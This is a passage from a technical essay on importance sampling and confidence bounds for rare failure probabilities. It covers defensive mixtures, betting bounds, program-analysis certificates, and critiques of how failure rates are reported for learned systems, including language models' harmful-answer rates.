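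1. **Regression.** A Gaussian process, a flexible model for smooth curves that also describes its own uncertainty, estimates m from the pairs of weights and outcomes. For outcomes that are either failure or success, it models the probability of failure. Yao and Tikhonov often use the logarithm of the weight as the input.
2. **Density.** A mixture of normal curves, cut off at zero and at a threshold, describes most of the weights. A generalised Pareto distribution describes the M largest, with the same M as in Pareto smoothing. Where p and q have derivatives, these help to estimate the tail index.
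3. **Quadrature.** The trapezoidal rule computes the integral on a grid of weights. If m and g were known, its error would shrink with the square of the number of grid points.
4. **Interval.** The tester draws many versions of m and g from their posterior distributions, which express the uncertainty remaining after the fit, and computes the integral for each. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

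If m were known exactly, the regression alone would reduce the variance of the estimate by the average of w² × m(w)(1 − m(w)) under the proposal, divided by n. This reduction is large when draws with equal weights often have different outcomes, and zero when the weight determines whether a case fails.

In the running example every draw is a failure, so m(w) is 1 and the estimate depends entirely on the tail. The method formally requires the proposal to cover normal operation, which this one does not, but the identity still holds because q covers every failure. The derivatives give k exactly here. In the typical bad run at λ = 4 with 1,000 draws, the fitted density then puts the estimate within 1% of μ if the grid covers the whole tail. One of Yao and Tikhonov's consistency results instead ends the integration at the largest observed weight, which makes the estimate at most about 0.82μ, no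 better than the raw average. For a finite sample, the end of the grid matters as much as the tail fit, even though the estimates under both rules converge to μ.

The interval also omits error in the fitted Pareto tail, because the posterior draws in the published algorithm vary the regression curve and the main part of the density but keep the tail fixed. At λ = 4 with 10,000 draws, the 300 largest weights account for 42% of μ. Changing k-hat from 0.75 to 0.65, with the scale adjusted to match, would lower the estimate by about 12%, and changing it to 0.85 would raise the estimate by about 28%. A tester could include this error by also drawing k and the scale from a posterior distribution, as the paper describes for a fit based on the weights alone.

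### The coverage and tail-probability experiments

Yao and Tikhonov measured the coverage of intervals for the mean of the first coordinate, using 10,000 draws in 32 dimensions. The proposal was a standard normal distribution, and the target was a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 − k) in each direction, which gives the weights a tail index of k. At k = 0.25, self-normalised importance sampling, Pareto smoothing and the new method all had approximately nominal coverage. At k = 0.75, coverage was far below nominal for self-normalised importance sampling and Pareto smoothing, but stayed close to nominal for the new method. The new method also had a clearly better interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value.

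This is encouraging, but the test is unusually favourable. The weight depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so by symmetry the first coordinate averages zero at every weight. The true m(w) is therefore zero, and so is the integral, whatever density the method fits to the weights. The experiment tests the regression's uncertainty estimates but hardly tests the Pareto tail. For a failure probability, m(w) is never negative, so an error in the tail directly affects the estimate.

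In this set-up, at k = 0.75 in 32 dimensions, about 98% of the target's probability lies at weights above the largest that 10,000 draws typically produce. An estimate of a failure probability would therefore depend almost entirely on extrapolating the tail.

In a second experiment, which is closer to failure testing, Yao and Tikhonov used the same family of distributions to estimate the probability that the first coordinate exceeds 2. This probability does vary with the weight. The new method had a substantially lower root mean squared error than the other two at k = 0.55 and 0.75, across the dimensions and sample sizes tried, and was at least as good as Pareto smoothing at k = 0.25. But at the two higher values of k, the errors of all three methods levelled off as the number of draws increased. The true probabilities were 4%, 9% and 16%, so the event was far from rare, and the experiment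 measured only the error of the estimate, not the coverage of the interval.

The method assumes independent draws and smooth densities that are positive everywhere. This rules out discrete parameters and truncated ranges unless the tester changes the density model. For example, it excludes Rubino and Tuffin's reliability system, where all draws on the same route to failure have the same weight. Few draws have large weights, so the regression relies on its prior assumptions in that range. This is a particular concern if failures are concentrated there.

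Yao and Tikhonov also caution that their intervals are Bayesian and have no guaranteed coverage in repeated experiments. In one application, a hidden Markov model of basketball data, the proposal missed the region containing most of the target's probability. The new method, Pareto smoothing and ordinary importance sampling all remained biased as the sample grew.

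## Intervals with guaranteed coverage and what they cost

Intervals that model the tail keep their coverage only if the tail has roughly the assumed shape. A tester who wants a guarantee at every sample size needs an upper limit on the weighted failures instead. Such a limit is easy to impose, but for rare failures the guarantee then usually requires more samples than plain sampling would.

### Why a guarantee needs an upper limit

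Bahadur and Savage's impossibility result has a short proof. Suppose a method computes from n draws an upper bound U that is at least the true mean in 95% of samples, for every distribution of non-negative values with a finite mean. Take any such distribution and modify it by replacing each draw, with small probability ε, with the huge value v/ε.

- The new mean is at least v, because the huge value alone contributes ε × v/ε.
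- With probability at least 1 − nε, a sample from the new distribution contains no huge value and looks like a sample from the original one.
- U must be at least v in 95% of samples from the new distribution. It must therefore be at least v in at least 95% − nε of samples from the original.

We can make ε as small and v as large as we like, so U must be infinite in 95% of samples. For example, a value of 100,000 with probability one in 100,000 adds 1 to the mean, but 99% of samples of 1,000 draws do not contain it. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) points out that a finite Markov chain can produce such values, so the problem also affects simple simulators.

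The mean of the weighted failures is a probability, so v cannot exceed 1. U must then be 1, which gives the tester no information.

Valid lower bounds for the mean of a non-negative variable need no assumption about its upper tail, because rare huge values can only raise the mean. Zhu and Duchi (2026) construct such bounds in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*. A safety claim needs an upper bound on the failure probability μ, and Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, describe how to get an upper bound from a lower one. The method uses the weighted non-failures, which equal the weight if the system does not fail and zero if it does. If the proposal covers normal operation, their mean is 1 − μ, so a lower bound on that mean gives an upper bound on μ, even if the weights have no upper limit. *A lower confidence sequence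 for the changing mean* (2022) applies the same method to simulated weights with infinite variance.

This approach needs a very large number of draws when failures are rare. Suppose 10% of the draws come from the operating distribution and the rest are all failures. A non-failure then has a weight of about 10 and turns up in about 10% of draws, so the weighted non-failures have a standard deviation of 3. Estimating their average to within one in a million takes about nine trillion draws. The approach does not work in the running example, because the proposal never produces a non-failure.

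### Capping the weights with a defensive mixture

A tester has an advantage over a statistician who faces an unknown distribution, because the tester chooses q and can build a limit into it. A defensive mixture, which *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* credits to Tim Hesterberg, draws a fraction α of the cases from p and the rest from another proposal r:

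q(x) = αp(x) + (1 − α)r(x).

Since q(x) is at least αp(x), no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1 the cap is 10.

The mixture does little harm when r is already good. Since q(x) is also at least (1 − α)r(x), the mean square of the weighted failures rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α), which is an increase of at most 11% for α = 0.1. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) studies how to choose α when r is learned and the fixed component can be any density that is positive everywhere. Its error bound has one term that is proportional to the error in the learned density and grows as α shrinks, and another that grows with α, so a poorly learned r needs a larger α.

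The cap does not fix the normal interval. In the running example with λ = 4 and α = 0.1, the variance is now finite but still about 36,000μ² per draw, so reducing the true standard error to 10% of μ takes 3.6 million draws. Out of 1,000 draws, about 900 still come from the old proposal, and the other 100 almost certainly contain no failure. A typical bad run therefore looks much as it did before, with an estimate near 0.82μ and an interval that excludes μ. No weighted failure in the sample comes near the cap of 10, which is nearly ten million times μ.

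### Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting bounds

Suppose every weighted failure lies between 0 and a known cap B. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% upper bound that is valid for every n:

U = μ̂ + B√(ln(20)/(2n)).

This bound is as wide for nearly constant data as for data that jump between 0 and B. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the estimated variance as well. Dietrich and colleagues rescale a bound by Maurer and Pontil to weighted failures, which gives

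U = μ̂ + s√(2 ln(40)/n) + 7B ln(40)/(3(n − 1)).

(Their theorem statement puts the last term under the square root by mistake, but it is correct in the proof.) The last term allows for large values that the sample may have missed, and it keeps the bound valid even when s is far too small. It shrinks like 1/n, faster than the term with s.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive tighter bounds from an imaginary game. For each candidate value v of the failure probability, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the true value is lower. Each draw Y multiplies the wealth by

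1 + c(v − Y),

where the gambler chooses the stake c before seeing the draw. The stake must lie between 0 and 1/(B − v), so that the wealth cannot become negative. If v is the true value, each factor averages 1 and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in a fair game ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The tester therefore rules out every v for which the gambler's wealth has reached 20, and U is the largest value that remains.

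If no draw is a failure and the gambler always stakes the maximum, the wealth after n draws is (B/(B − v))ⁿ. The wealth reaches 20 when v is about 3B/n. For plain sampling, B is 1, which gives the familiar limit of 3/n.

The maximum stake is risky because a single weighted failure equal to B would reduce the wealth to zero. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest limiting the stake to half or three-quarters of the maximum. At half the maximum, the bound for a sample with no failures becomes 6B/n. Their stakes also adapt to the variance of the earlier draws. In their simulations, betting intervals were clearly narrower than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals, especially for asymmetric, low-variance data, which a good proposal produces.

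The table compares the bounds for two caps. The bounds for the cap of 10 are for a sample in which all the weighted failures are tiny, as in the bad run above. The bounds for the cap of 2μ, which applies in the running example at λ = 0.5, are for a typical sample and a stake suited to the variance.

| Bound | Distance above the estimate, B = 10, n = 1,000 | Draws for a distance of one in a million, B = 10 | Distance above the estimate, B = 2μ, n = 1,000 |
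|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 39 percentage points | 150 trillion | 7.7% of μ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.6 percentage points | 86 million | 6.7% of μ |
| Betting, largest useful stake | 3.0 percentage points | 30 million | 4.5% of μ |

For comparison, the normal upper bound in the last column would lie 3% of μ above the estimate.

In large samples, intervals with guaranteed coverage are typically wider than the normal interval by a moderate constant factor. According to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the half-width of a two-sided 95% interval approaches 2.96σ/√n for Maurer and Pontil's method and 2.72σ/√n for their own version of empirical Bernstein, compared with 1.96σ/√n for the normal interval. However, *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that an interval based on a test by Gaffke is asymptotically efficient, so for a fixed distribution it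 becomes as narrow as the normal interval as n grows. Zhu and Duchi extend the exact binomial test to all non-negative data and obtain similarly efficient lower bounds. Applying their method to B − Y gives upper bounds on μ.

None of these improvements removes the term of about 3B/n, which dominates when B is much larger than the weighted failures in the sample.

### Stopping when the result looks good

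Many testers keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough, but an ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size fixed in advance. Each recalculation is another chance to miss the true value. If a tester recalculates a normal interval after every draw and never stops, the interval will exclude the true value at some point with probability 1, even if the data are normal.

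A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 95%. The tester can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. The betting method produces confidence sequences directly, because Ville's inequality applies to the gambler's wealth at every stage. For a run without failures, checking early does not loosen the bound of about 3B/n, which holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. In general, confidence sequences are somewhat wider than fixed-sample intervals and can shrink no faster than √(ln(ln n)/n), compared with 1/√n for fixed-sample intervals.

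The proposal can also change during the run. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues allow this as long as each proposal depends only on earlier draws. Each weighted failure indicator still has mean μ given those draws, so the game for the true value remains fair. A tester can improve r as failures occur and still use all the draws for the bound, provided α stays above a fixed minimum.

They also warn against relying on the largest possible weight when typical weights are much smaller. In their example, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most of the weights for treated patients are 5, but the cap is 1,000. Their sequences, which use the mirrored outcomes described above, depend on the observed variance instead of the cap. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) uses the fact that the weights must average 1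 by letting the gambler bet on the weights as well as the weighted outcomes.

### Clipping with an allowance

Clipping imposes a cap after the draws instead of through the proposal. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, used it to predict from logged data how changes to the Bing search engine's advertising system would have affected clicks. They set every weight above a limit R to zero, which makes the remaining values bounded but the estimate too low. The missing part of μ cannot exceed the probability, under the operating distribution, of a case with a weight above R. They add this probability to the upper bound as a separate allowance:

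U = (upper bound on the clipped mean) + (upper bound on the probability of the removed cases).

If the uncertainty in the clipped mean is large, the tester needs more draws. If the allowance is large, the tester should change the proposal, because it samples some cases too rarely. The theory requires the tester to choose R before seeing the data. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that they departed from this requirement by setting R to the fifth-largest weight in the sample.

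In the running example at λ = 4 with 1,000 draws, suppose the tester sets R to 44μ in advance. This removes the severities that the proposal reaches once in 1,000 draws, and their probability under p is exactly 0.18μ. The upper bound is the clipped mean of about 0.82μ, plus this 0.18μ as an allowance for the removed severities, plus 0.54μ for sampling error from the empirical Bernstein bound. The total of 1.54μ is loose, but it covers the true value even in a typical bad run, where the normal bound is only 0.92μ. Setting R to 9μ raises the allowance to 0.30μ but lowers the total to 1.15μ, because the sampling error is much smaller.

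This example makes clipping look better than it is. The allowance is exactly right because all of the removed cases are failures. More importantly, the tester knows that no failure lies below 13.8. The proposal never draws cases below 13.8, so a tester without this knowledge would have to count all of them as removed, and the allowance would be almost 1.

Bottou and colleagues estimate the allowance from the clipped weights, which works for click rates of a few percent but is far too imprecise for failure rates near one in a million. It is better to draw cases from p and compute their weights without running the system. If none of three million such cases has a weight above R, the allowance is at most one in a million with 95% confidence.

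### Median-of-means

Median-of-means needs a limit on the variance instead of a cap. The tester divides the n draws into nine equal blocks and takes the median of the nine block averages. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, each block average lies more than √3 of its own standard errors below μ with probability at most 1/4. The median can be that low only if at least five of the nine block averages are, and the probability of that is at most 4.9%. A block average has three times the standard error of the full average, so

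U = median + 5.2σ/√n

is a valid 95% upper bound for any distribution with variance σ².

At λ = 1.25 with 1,000 draws, this bound lies 4% of μ above the median, compared with 1.3% for the normal bound. When λ is 2 or more, the variance is infinite and the method gives no bound. The σ in the formula must be the true value or an upper limit on it, because the sample estimate is too low in runs without large weights. Zhu and Duchi note that very skewed data often provide no credible limit on the variance.

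A defensive mixture caps every weight at 1/α, so the variance of the weighted failures is at most μ/α. When the median is zero, the resulting bound on μ is 27/(αn), nine times the betting bound.

### The price of an unseen failure region

The 3B/n in the betting bound is not a weakness of that method. Suppose the system has an unknown failure region with probability m under p, and r never produces cases from it. Each draw from the mixture lands there with probability αm, so the chance that all n draws miss it is about e^(−αmn). This is at least 5% whenever m is at most

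3/(αn).

A sample with no draws from this region looks the same whether or not the region exists, so if no draw has failed, any valid 95% upper bound must be at least about 3/(αn).

| Share drawn from p | Draws to certify one in a million, no failures | Of these, draws from p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 3 million | 3 million |
| 0.5 | 6 million | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 30 million | 3 million |
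| 0.01 | 300 million | 3 million |

As the last column shows, only the draws from p count toward the guarantee when failures may lie in a region that r cannot reach. With α = 0.1, 30 million runs therefore give the same guarantee as three million plain ones. The other 27 million improve the estimate for the failures that r does reach. With the same α and only 1,000 draws in total, a tester cannot certify a failure probability below 3%.

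The cost falls if the tester can rule out failures in most of the operating distribution. The weights of cases that cannot fail then no longer matter. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) makes a related point about accuracy, which depends only on the weights inside the failure region. Suppose the tester knows that every failure lies in some region A with operating probability a, and draws from p restricted to A. Every weight is then a, and n draws without a failure give an upper bound of 3a/n. In the running example, the severity is exponential and a is easy to calculate:

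| Tester knows that the system never fails below | Probability of the remaining cases | Failure-free draws to certify one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no knowledge) | 1 | 3 million |
| 5 | 0.67% | 20,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 135 |

If the failure region is fully known, the guarantee requires few draws, even when every draw fails. At λ = 0.5, no failure has a weight above 2μ, or about two in a million, so with 1,000 draws Hoeffding's upper bound is at most 8% of μ above the estimate. A defensive mixture with α = 0.1 would need tens of millions of draws to get within one in a million.

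The bound that needs few draws depends on the claim that no failure lies below 13.8. If the system also failed at some severities around 9, draws from this proposal would never include them, and the bound would stay near one in a million whatever the true failure rate. A guarantee from few draws therefore requires knowledge of the failure region from a source other than the draws.

Dietrich and colleagues tested a mix of importance sampling and plain sampling on a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37%. They learned an approximate failure region and drew 15% of the cases from it and 85% from p, which caps the weights at 1.18. The learned region missed some failures, but the draws from p could still find them. With a million draws and a confidence of 99.9999%, the importance-sampling bound was 1.38% and the exact binomial bound from plain sampling was 1.43%. On a simpler braking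 problem with a failure rate of 0.845%, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain sampling. Both failure rates are high enough for plain sampling to work well, so these tests do not show how the method performs when failures are rare.

### Certificates from program analysis

For some programs, a tester can prove where failures are impossible. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, by Arnab Ray and Aalok Thakkar, combines such proofs with sampling. Ray and Thakkar argue that a reliability requirement calls for a certificate, meaning an interval with guaranteed confidence, and that a point estimate or an asymptotic interval is not enough. The guarantee must also hold even if the results determine when sampling stops.

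Their tool, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions according to the branches in the program. In each region it chooses between two actions:

- It can ask a solver, a program that decides logical statements about integers, to prove that the outcome is the same for every input in the region. If the proof succeeds, the region adds nothing to the error.
- It can run the program on inputs drawn from p restricted to the region, and bound the failure rate there with a confidence sequence by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

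The half-width of the final interval is the sum of the regions' sampling errors, each weighted by the region's probability, plus the total probability of the regions that neither action has reached. DiSE always takes the action with the largest predicted reduction in half-width per unit of effort.

In one example, a safety monitor can fail only if its input is at least 50, which happens in 0.57% of cases. One call to the solver is enough to rule out failure in the other 99.43%. The failure condition for inputs of at least 50 may be too complicated for the solver, so DiSE samples from that range. Each of these runs is about 175 times more likely to have an input in the range than an ordinary run.

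Ray and Thakkar tested DiSE on a program that flags heavy loads, which occur in about 0.67% of cases. The task was to decide whether this rate was above or below a given threshold. DiSE needed about 520 runs, even as the gap between the threshold and the true rate shrank by five orders of magnitude. Plain sampling gave no answer within 200,000 runs once the gap was 0.05 percentage points or less.

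They also ran three methods on 126 programs from a software-verification competition, with a budget of 2,000 runs each:

| Method | Median half-width | Programs with an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Proofs only | 0.043 | 51 |
| DiSE | 0.0030 | 59 |

DiSE did at least as well as the proofs alone on 121 programs. It did better than plain sampling on 64 programs and worse on 62. Plain sampling had the smaller median interval width because many of the rates were close to zero, where its intervals are narrow. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DiSE, because plain sampling used Wilson intervals, which are approximate and don't have guaranteed coverage. In a separate test, plain sampling was also faster for events more common than about 1%, because the proofs take time.

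The advantage grows as the requirement gets stricter. To certify a failure rate of one in a billion, plain sampling needs three billion runs without a failure. Ray and Thakkar calculate that three million runs in the remaining region are enough if the solver has settled all but a thousandth of the operating distribution, and 3,000 if it has settled all but a millionth. These figures use the 3a/n rule above, and DiSE's confidence sequences would require somewhat more runs.

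The framework also allows importance sampling to estimate the probability of a region that is too complicated to calculate exactly. The estimate must have its own bound that is valid at every sample size, and bounded weights are sufficient for this. A poor proposal then gives a wider final interval than a better one would, but the interval remains valid. None of the experiments used this option, because every input range was small enough to enumerate.

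The proofs also restrict which programs DiSE can handle. DiSE requires a deterministic program with a finite set of integer inputs, a known operating distribution with independent inputs, and conditions that the solver can express in linear arithmetic. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 competition programs and excluded 158 that used unsupported features such as pointers or floating-point numbers, 147 that exceeded the time limit, 86 that had no variable input and 84 that caused errors during analysis.

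## Reporting a failure probability for a learned system

Proofs of the kind DiSE uses are suited to small integer programs and can rarely certify a neural network. Most published failure probabilities for learned systems come from sampling, and readers have to judge them by what the authors chose to report.

### What recent studies report

In 2026, Dietrich and colleagues bounded the probability that a simulated quadrotor leaves its permitted range of heights. The quadrotor's controller is conventional, but the testers learned its failure region from labelled runs. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, by Paweł Lorek and colleagues, also from 2026, estimates how often random changes to the parameters of ResNet-18, an image classifier, raise its loss above a set level.

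The other two studies concern language models. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a model answers a given query harmfully. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a small model ranks one particular token first when given random text.

| | Dietrich and colleagues | Lorek and colleagues | Angell and colleagues | Parulekar and Liu |
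|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Quadrotor | ResNet-18 | Five language models | Three small transformers |
| Operating distribution p | Truncated normal over starting states | Normal changes to 62 groups of parameters | The model's own responses to one query | One of eight distributions of input text |
| Draws | 1 million | 100,000 in each of 20 runs | 1,000 per query | A limited computing budget |
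| Result | At most 1.38% | 57 per million (best method with guaranteed finite variance) | From 45% down to 5 in a trillion | Compared for true values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ |
| Error measure | Guaranteed bound, 99.9999% confidence | Coefficient of variation and log error | Average log ratio to plain sampling | Several loss functions |
| Checks | Bounds from plain sampling | Count of runs with a zero or non-finite estimate | Comparison of several proposals | Repeated runs for the same token |
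| Reference value | 1.37%, from 100 million plain runs | 60 per million, from 50 million plain runs | 10,000 plain responses per query | About 4.3 billion random inputs |

Only the quadrotor result is a confidence bound, and its failure rate is high enough for plain sampling to work well. The main results for the rarer failures are point estimates, judged by comparison with a reference value that a tester of a new system does not have.

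### Where the reference values run out

All four reference values come from plain sampling, so they are least precise for the rarest failures. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated their comparison without the noisiest reference values.

The gap is wider for harmful answers. With 10,000 responses per query, Phi-4, one of the five models, gave at least one harmful answer to only 27% of the 313 test queries. Angell and colleagues left out every query with a plain estimate of zero, so the comparison of weighted and plain estimates for this model covers only that 27%. The exclusion also distorts the comparison on the remaining queries. A query with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer among 10,000 responses.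 When it does, the plain estimate is at least ten times too high, so a correct weighted estimate looks at least ten times too low.

The smallest nonzero estimate in the study is 5 × 10⁻¹², for one query to Phi-4. With plain sampling, ten thousand responses without a harmful answer would only show that the rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, a bound 60 million times higher. The table with this estimate gives no confidence intervals, and it lists another model's estimate for the same query as 0.0. A reader could take that zero to mean that the model is safe, but it answered a reworded version of the query harmfully in an estimated 14% of cases.

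The reference value in the ResNet-18 study has a different weakness, which is that it comes from a linear approximation to the change in loss. Lorek and colleagues used the approximation because running the network for every draw would be slow. The approximation is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is also normal, and a formula gives its failure probability exactly as a tail area. The benchmark therefore tests the estimators on a linear function and provides little evidence about how often the real network fails.

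The formula could also explain why several of the methods agree on about 57 per million, with a spread of around 1%, while the reference value is 60 per million. Fifty million plain runs have a standard error of about 1.8% at this rate, so the gap is roughly three standard errors. The reference value may be slightly too high, because the failure threshold was chosen to give a probability of approximately 60 per million.

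### Summary statistics that favour bad estimates

Lorek and colleagues report spreads and log errors over 20 runs, but no confidence intervals, effective sample sizes or k-hat values. One of their comparison methods shows how misleading the reported statistics can be. Its proposal is a mixture of 16 normal distributions, fitted by the cross-entropy method, with each component kept wide enough to guarantee that the estimate has finite variance. They trained one proposal for each problem and evaluated it 20 times with 100,000 draws.

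| | ResNet-18 approximation | Linear test function, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value, per million | 60 | 233 (exact) |
| Lowest of 20 estimates, per million | 3.7 | 0.002 |
| Highest of 20 estimates, per million | 1,076 | 778 |
| Average of 20 estimates, per million | 119 | 39 |
| Reported coefficient of variation | 60% | 64% |
| Reported variance reduction over plain sampling | 47 times | 382 million times |
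| Runs counted as failed | 0 | 0 |

The reported coefficient of variation is probably an average of the values that each run estimated from its own draws, which are too small in runs without large weights. It cannot be the spread between runs, because for ResNet-18 the highest estimate alone implies a standard deviation of at least 180% of the average estimate.

On the linear function, a single run accounts for more than 99% of the sum of all 20 estimates. A tester who dropped that run as an outlier would report an average more than a thousand times too low. Yet this method has by far the best reported variance reduction on the problem, because a run that gives an estimate of 0.002 per million also gives a tiny variance estimate. The failure count omits such runs because it includes only those with a zero or non-finite estimate.

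Lorek and colleagues publish the lowest and highest estimates, without which a reader would have little reason to suspect such a wide spread. They also warn that a finite variance does not guarantee accuracy at a fixed sample size.

Parulekar and Liu address a related problem, estimates of exactly zero. Importance sampling over input text often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so their estimated probability was zero. Two common error measures, the squared error of the logarithm and the Itakura–Saito loss, are undefined at zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by first passing each method's estimates through a fitted formula, but fitting it requires the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates.

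The best-performing method depended on the loss function. The Itakura–Saito loss for a true value μ and an estimate m is μ/m − ln(μ/m) − 1. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under it, a method that tends to overestimate performed best. Under a roughly symmetric loss, a less biased method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. Researchers who rank estimators for safety work should therefore state how they weigh underestimates against overestimates.

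### Missed failure regions since Deep-PrAE

Importance sampling is also common in simulation tests of automated driving, according to the review *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Arief and colleagues made an early attempt to protect such tests against missed failure regions, called Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE). They trained a neural network on runs labelled safe or failed and used it to outline a region meant to contain every failure. The probability of that region is an upper bound on μ, and the proposal covers the region's most likely points. They tried the method on an intelligent driving algorithm. The bound depends on the assumption that making a failing case more extreme in every coordinate never makes it safe.

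Later methods drop this assumption and search more widely, but they lose the upper bound. Lorek and colleagues first move the proposal towards the failures through a series of easier thresholds, then fit it closely. They tested their method on a function with three peaks. Of 1,000 gradient searches from random starting points, 499 ended at one peak, 501 at another and none at the third. Their search placed part of the proposal at each peak, but they acknowledge that it can still miss regions in other problems.

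The heavy-tailed proposal of Gao and Karniadakis is another remedy, and it did well on their own test problems. Lorek and colleagues ran a public implementation of it on a 40-dimensional problem with a failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and got an estimate of 9 × 10⁻²⁴. On the four-dimensional version, the estimate was 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. A method's success on low-dimensional problems is therefore weak evidence that its estimate on a high-dimensional one is accurate.

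Liu and colleagues avoid a learned proposal by copying promising partial responses from the original language model. This removes the risk of a badly fitted proposal, but the tester still has to recognise which partial responses are promising.

### Three views of honest reporting

Some testers would withhold the estimate whenever it fails a diagnostic. The best argument for this is that it prevents readers from using the estimate without its caveats. A reader who sees "0.84 per million" in a summary will rarely look up k-hat, and when k-hat is above the threshold, the reported standard error is too small.

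The main objection is that the diagnostics pass most easily in the runs that miss the largest weights. In the running example at λ = 4 with 1,000 draws, 37% of runs are bad runs with no draw beyond z\*. About two-thirds of them pass the k-hat check, compared with 15% of the others. If testers publish only the runs that pass, bad runs make up

0.37 × 0.67/(0.37 × 0.67 + 0.63 × 0.15) = 72%

of the published results. The filter nearly doubles their share. A stricter filter, such as a largest-weight share below 1%, would reject practically every run at this sample size, so the tester would have nothing to publish.

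Others would publish only bounds with guaranteed coverage. Ray and Thakkar argue for this in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, noting that an estimated failure rate of 0.003 does not show how confident one can be that the true rate exceeds a limit of 0.001. With three failures in 1,000 plain runs, the exact 95% interval is 0.0006 to 0.0087, so the system may well meet the limit. With 300 failures in 100,000 runs, it almost certainly exceeds the limit. A confidence sequence also stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

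The objection to this view is that plain sampling gives a loose bound on rare failures. If 10,000 plain responses to a query contain no harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is 3 in 10,000. For a bound that holds for all 313 queries at once, it rises to ln(313/0.05)/10,000, or 8.7 in 10,000. A model that answers a million such queries a day could then give up to 870 harmful answers a day without contradicting the bound.

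Importance sampling does not easily lower this figure for language models, because a response consists of many tokens. Angell and colleagues can mix the original model into their proposal, but they do so separately at each token. If the original model has a share α at each step, each token's weight is at most 1/α, so the weight of t tokens is at most (1/α)ᵗ. With α = 0.5 and 20 tokens, the cap is about a million. Keeping the cap at 1/α requires a defensive mixture that draws each whole response from either the original model or the proposal. Even then, the guarantee takes at least as many draws from the original model as plain sampling does.

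A third option is to publish an interval based on a model of the tail and state the model's assumptions. This interval uses information that a guaranteed bound does not, and it gives decision-makers a usable number at realistic sample sizes. In Peng's simulations, such an interval had roughly its stated coverage at tail indices where the normal interval's coverage was far too low.

Its weakness is that the data cannot confirm the assumptions where they matter most. Parulekar and Liu give examples where the correct answer is known. One method they tested splits a model's internal activations into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, which turns n observations into n² artificial ones. The parts are not actually independent, and the method overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method samples activations from a fitted Student t distribution. It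 had less bias overall but produced some severe underestimates, which they attribute to a poor fit in the tail. Both methods avoid estimates of zero, so a single result does not show whether it is too high or too low.

A safety claim should start with the guaranteed bound if that bound is low enough to be useful. Otherwise, a model-based bound is better than one based on a normal approximation, provided the sentence that gives the number also states the model's assumption. The report should include the diagnostics whatever their values, because using them to decide what to publish makes the published results worse.

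### The running example as usually reported

Suppose a tester runs the example with λ = 4 and 1,000 draws and gets a typical bad run. A common way to report it would be:

> The estimated failure probability is 0.84 per million (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95), from 1,000 importance-sampling draws with an effective sample size of 177.

Every number in the report is calculated correctly, and the report includes a diagnostic, but the true value of 1.016 per million lies outside the interval. The reader also cannot tell whether this was the only run, whether the tester stopped when the interval looked narrow enough, or which cases could never have been drawn from the proposal distribution.

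### The same example reported in full

A more careful tester writes a plan before the first draw. The plan is to do ten runs of 1,000 draws, add no further draws, fit the tail to the 300 largest weighted failures, and use 300,000 ordinary runs to look for failures below 13.8. Suppose the ten runs are the typical set from the section on repeated runs, and the ordinary runs show no failure below 13.8.

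| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overall upper bound | 13.5 per million, with about 95% confidence |
| Failures above 13.8 | At most 1.17 per million (97.5%, tail-corrected mean, assuming a power-law tail) |
| Failures below 13.8 | At most 12.3 per million (97.5%, exact bound from 300,000 ordinary runs without a failure there) |
| Point estimate | 0.96 per million, plain average of all weighted failures |
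| Number of failures | 10,000 in 10,000 weighted draws |
| ESS on failures | 300 |
| Largest-weight share | 4.4% |
| k-hat | 0.74, standard error 0.10; above the threshold of 0.7 |
| Estimates from the ten runs, per million | 0.80, 0.83, 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 1.00, 1.08, 1.35 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.16 per million, or 17% of the average |
| Runs excluded | None |
| Stopping rule | Sample sizes fixed before the first draw |

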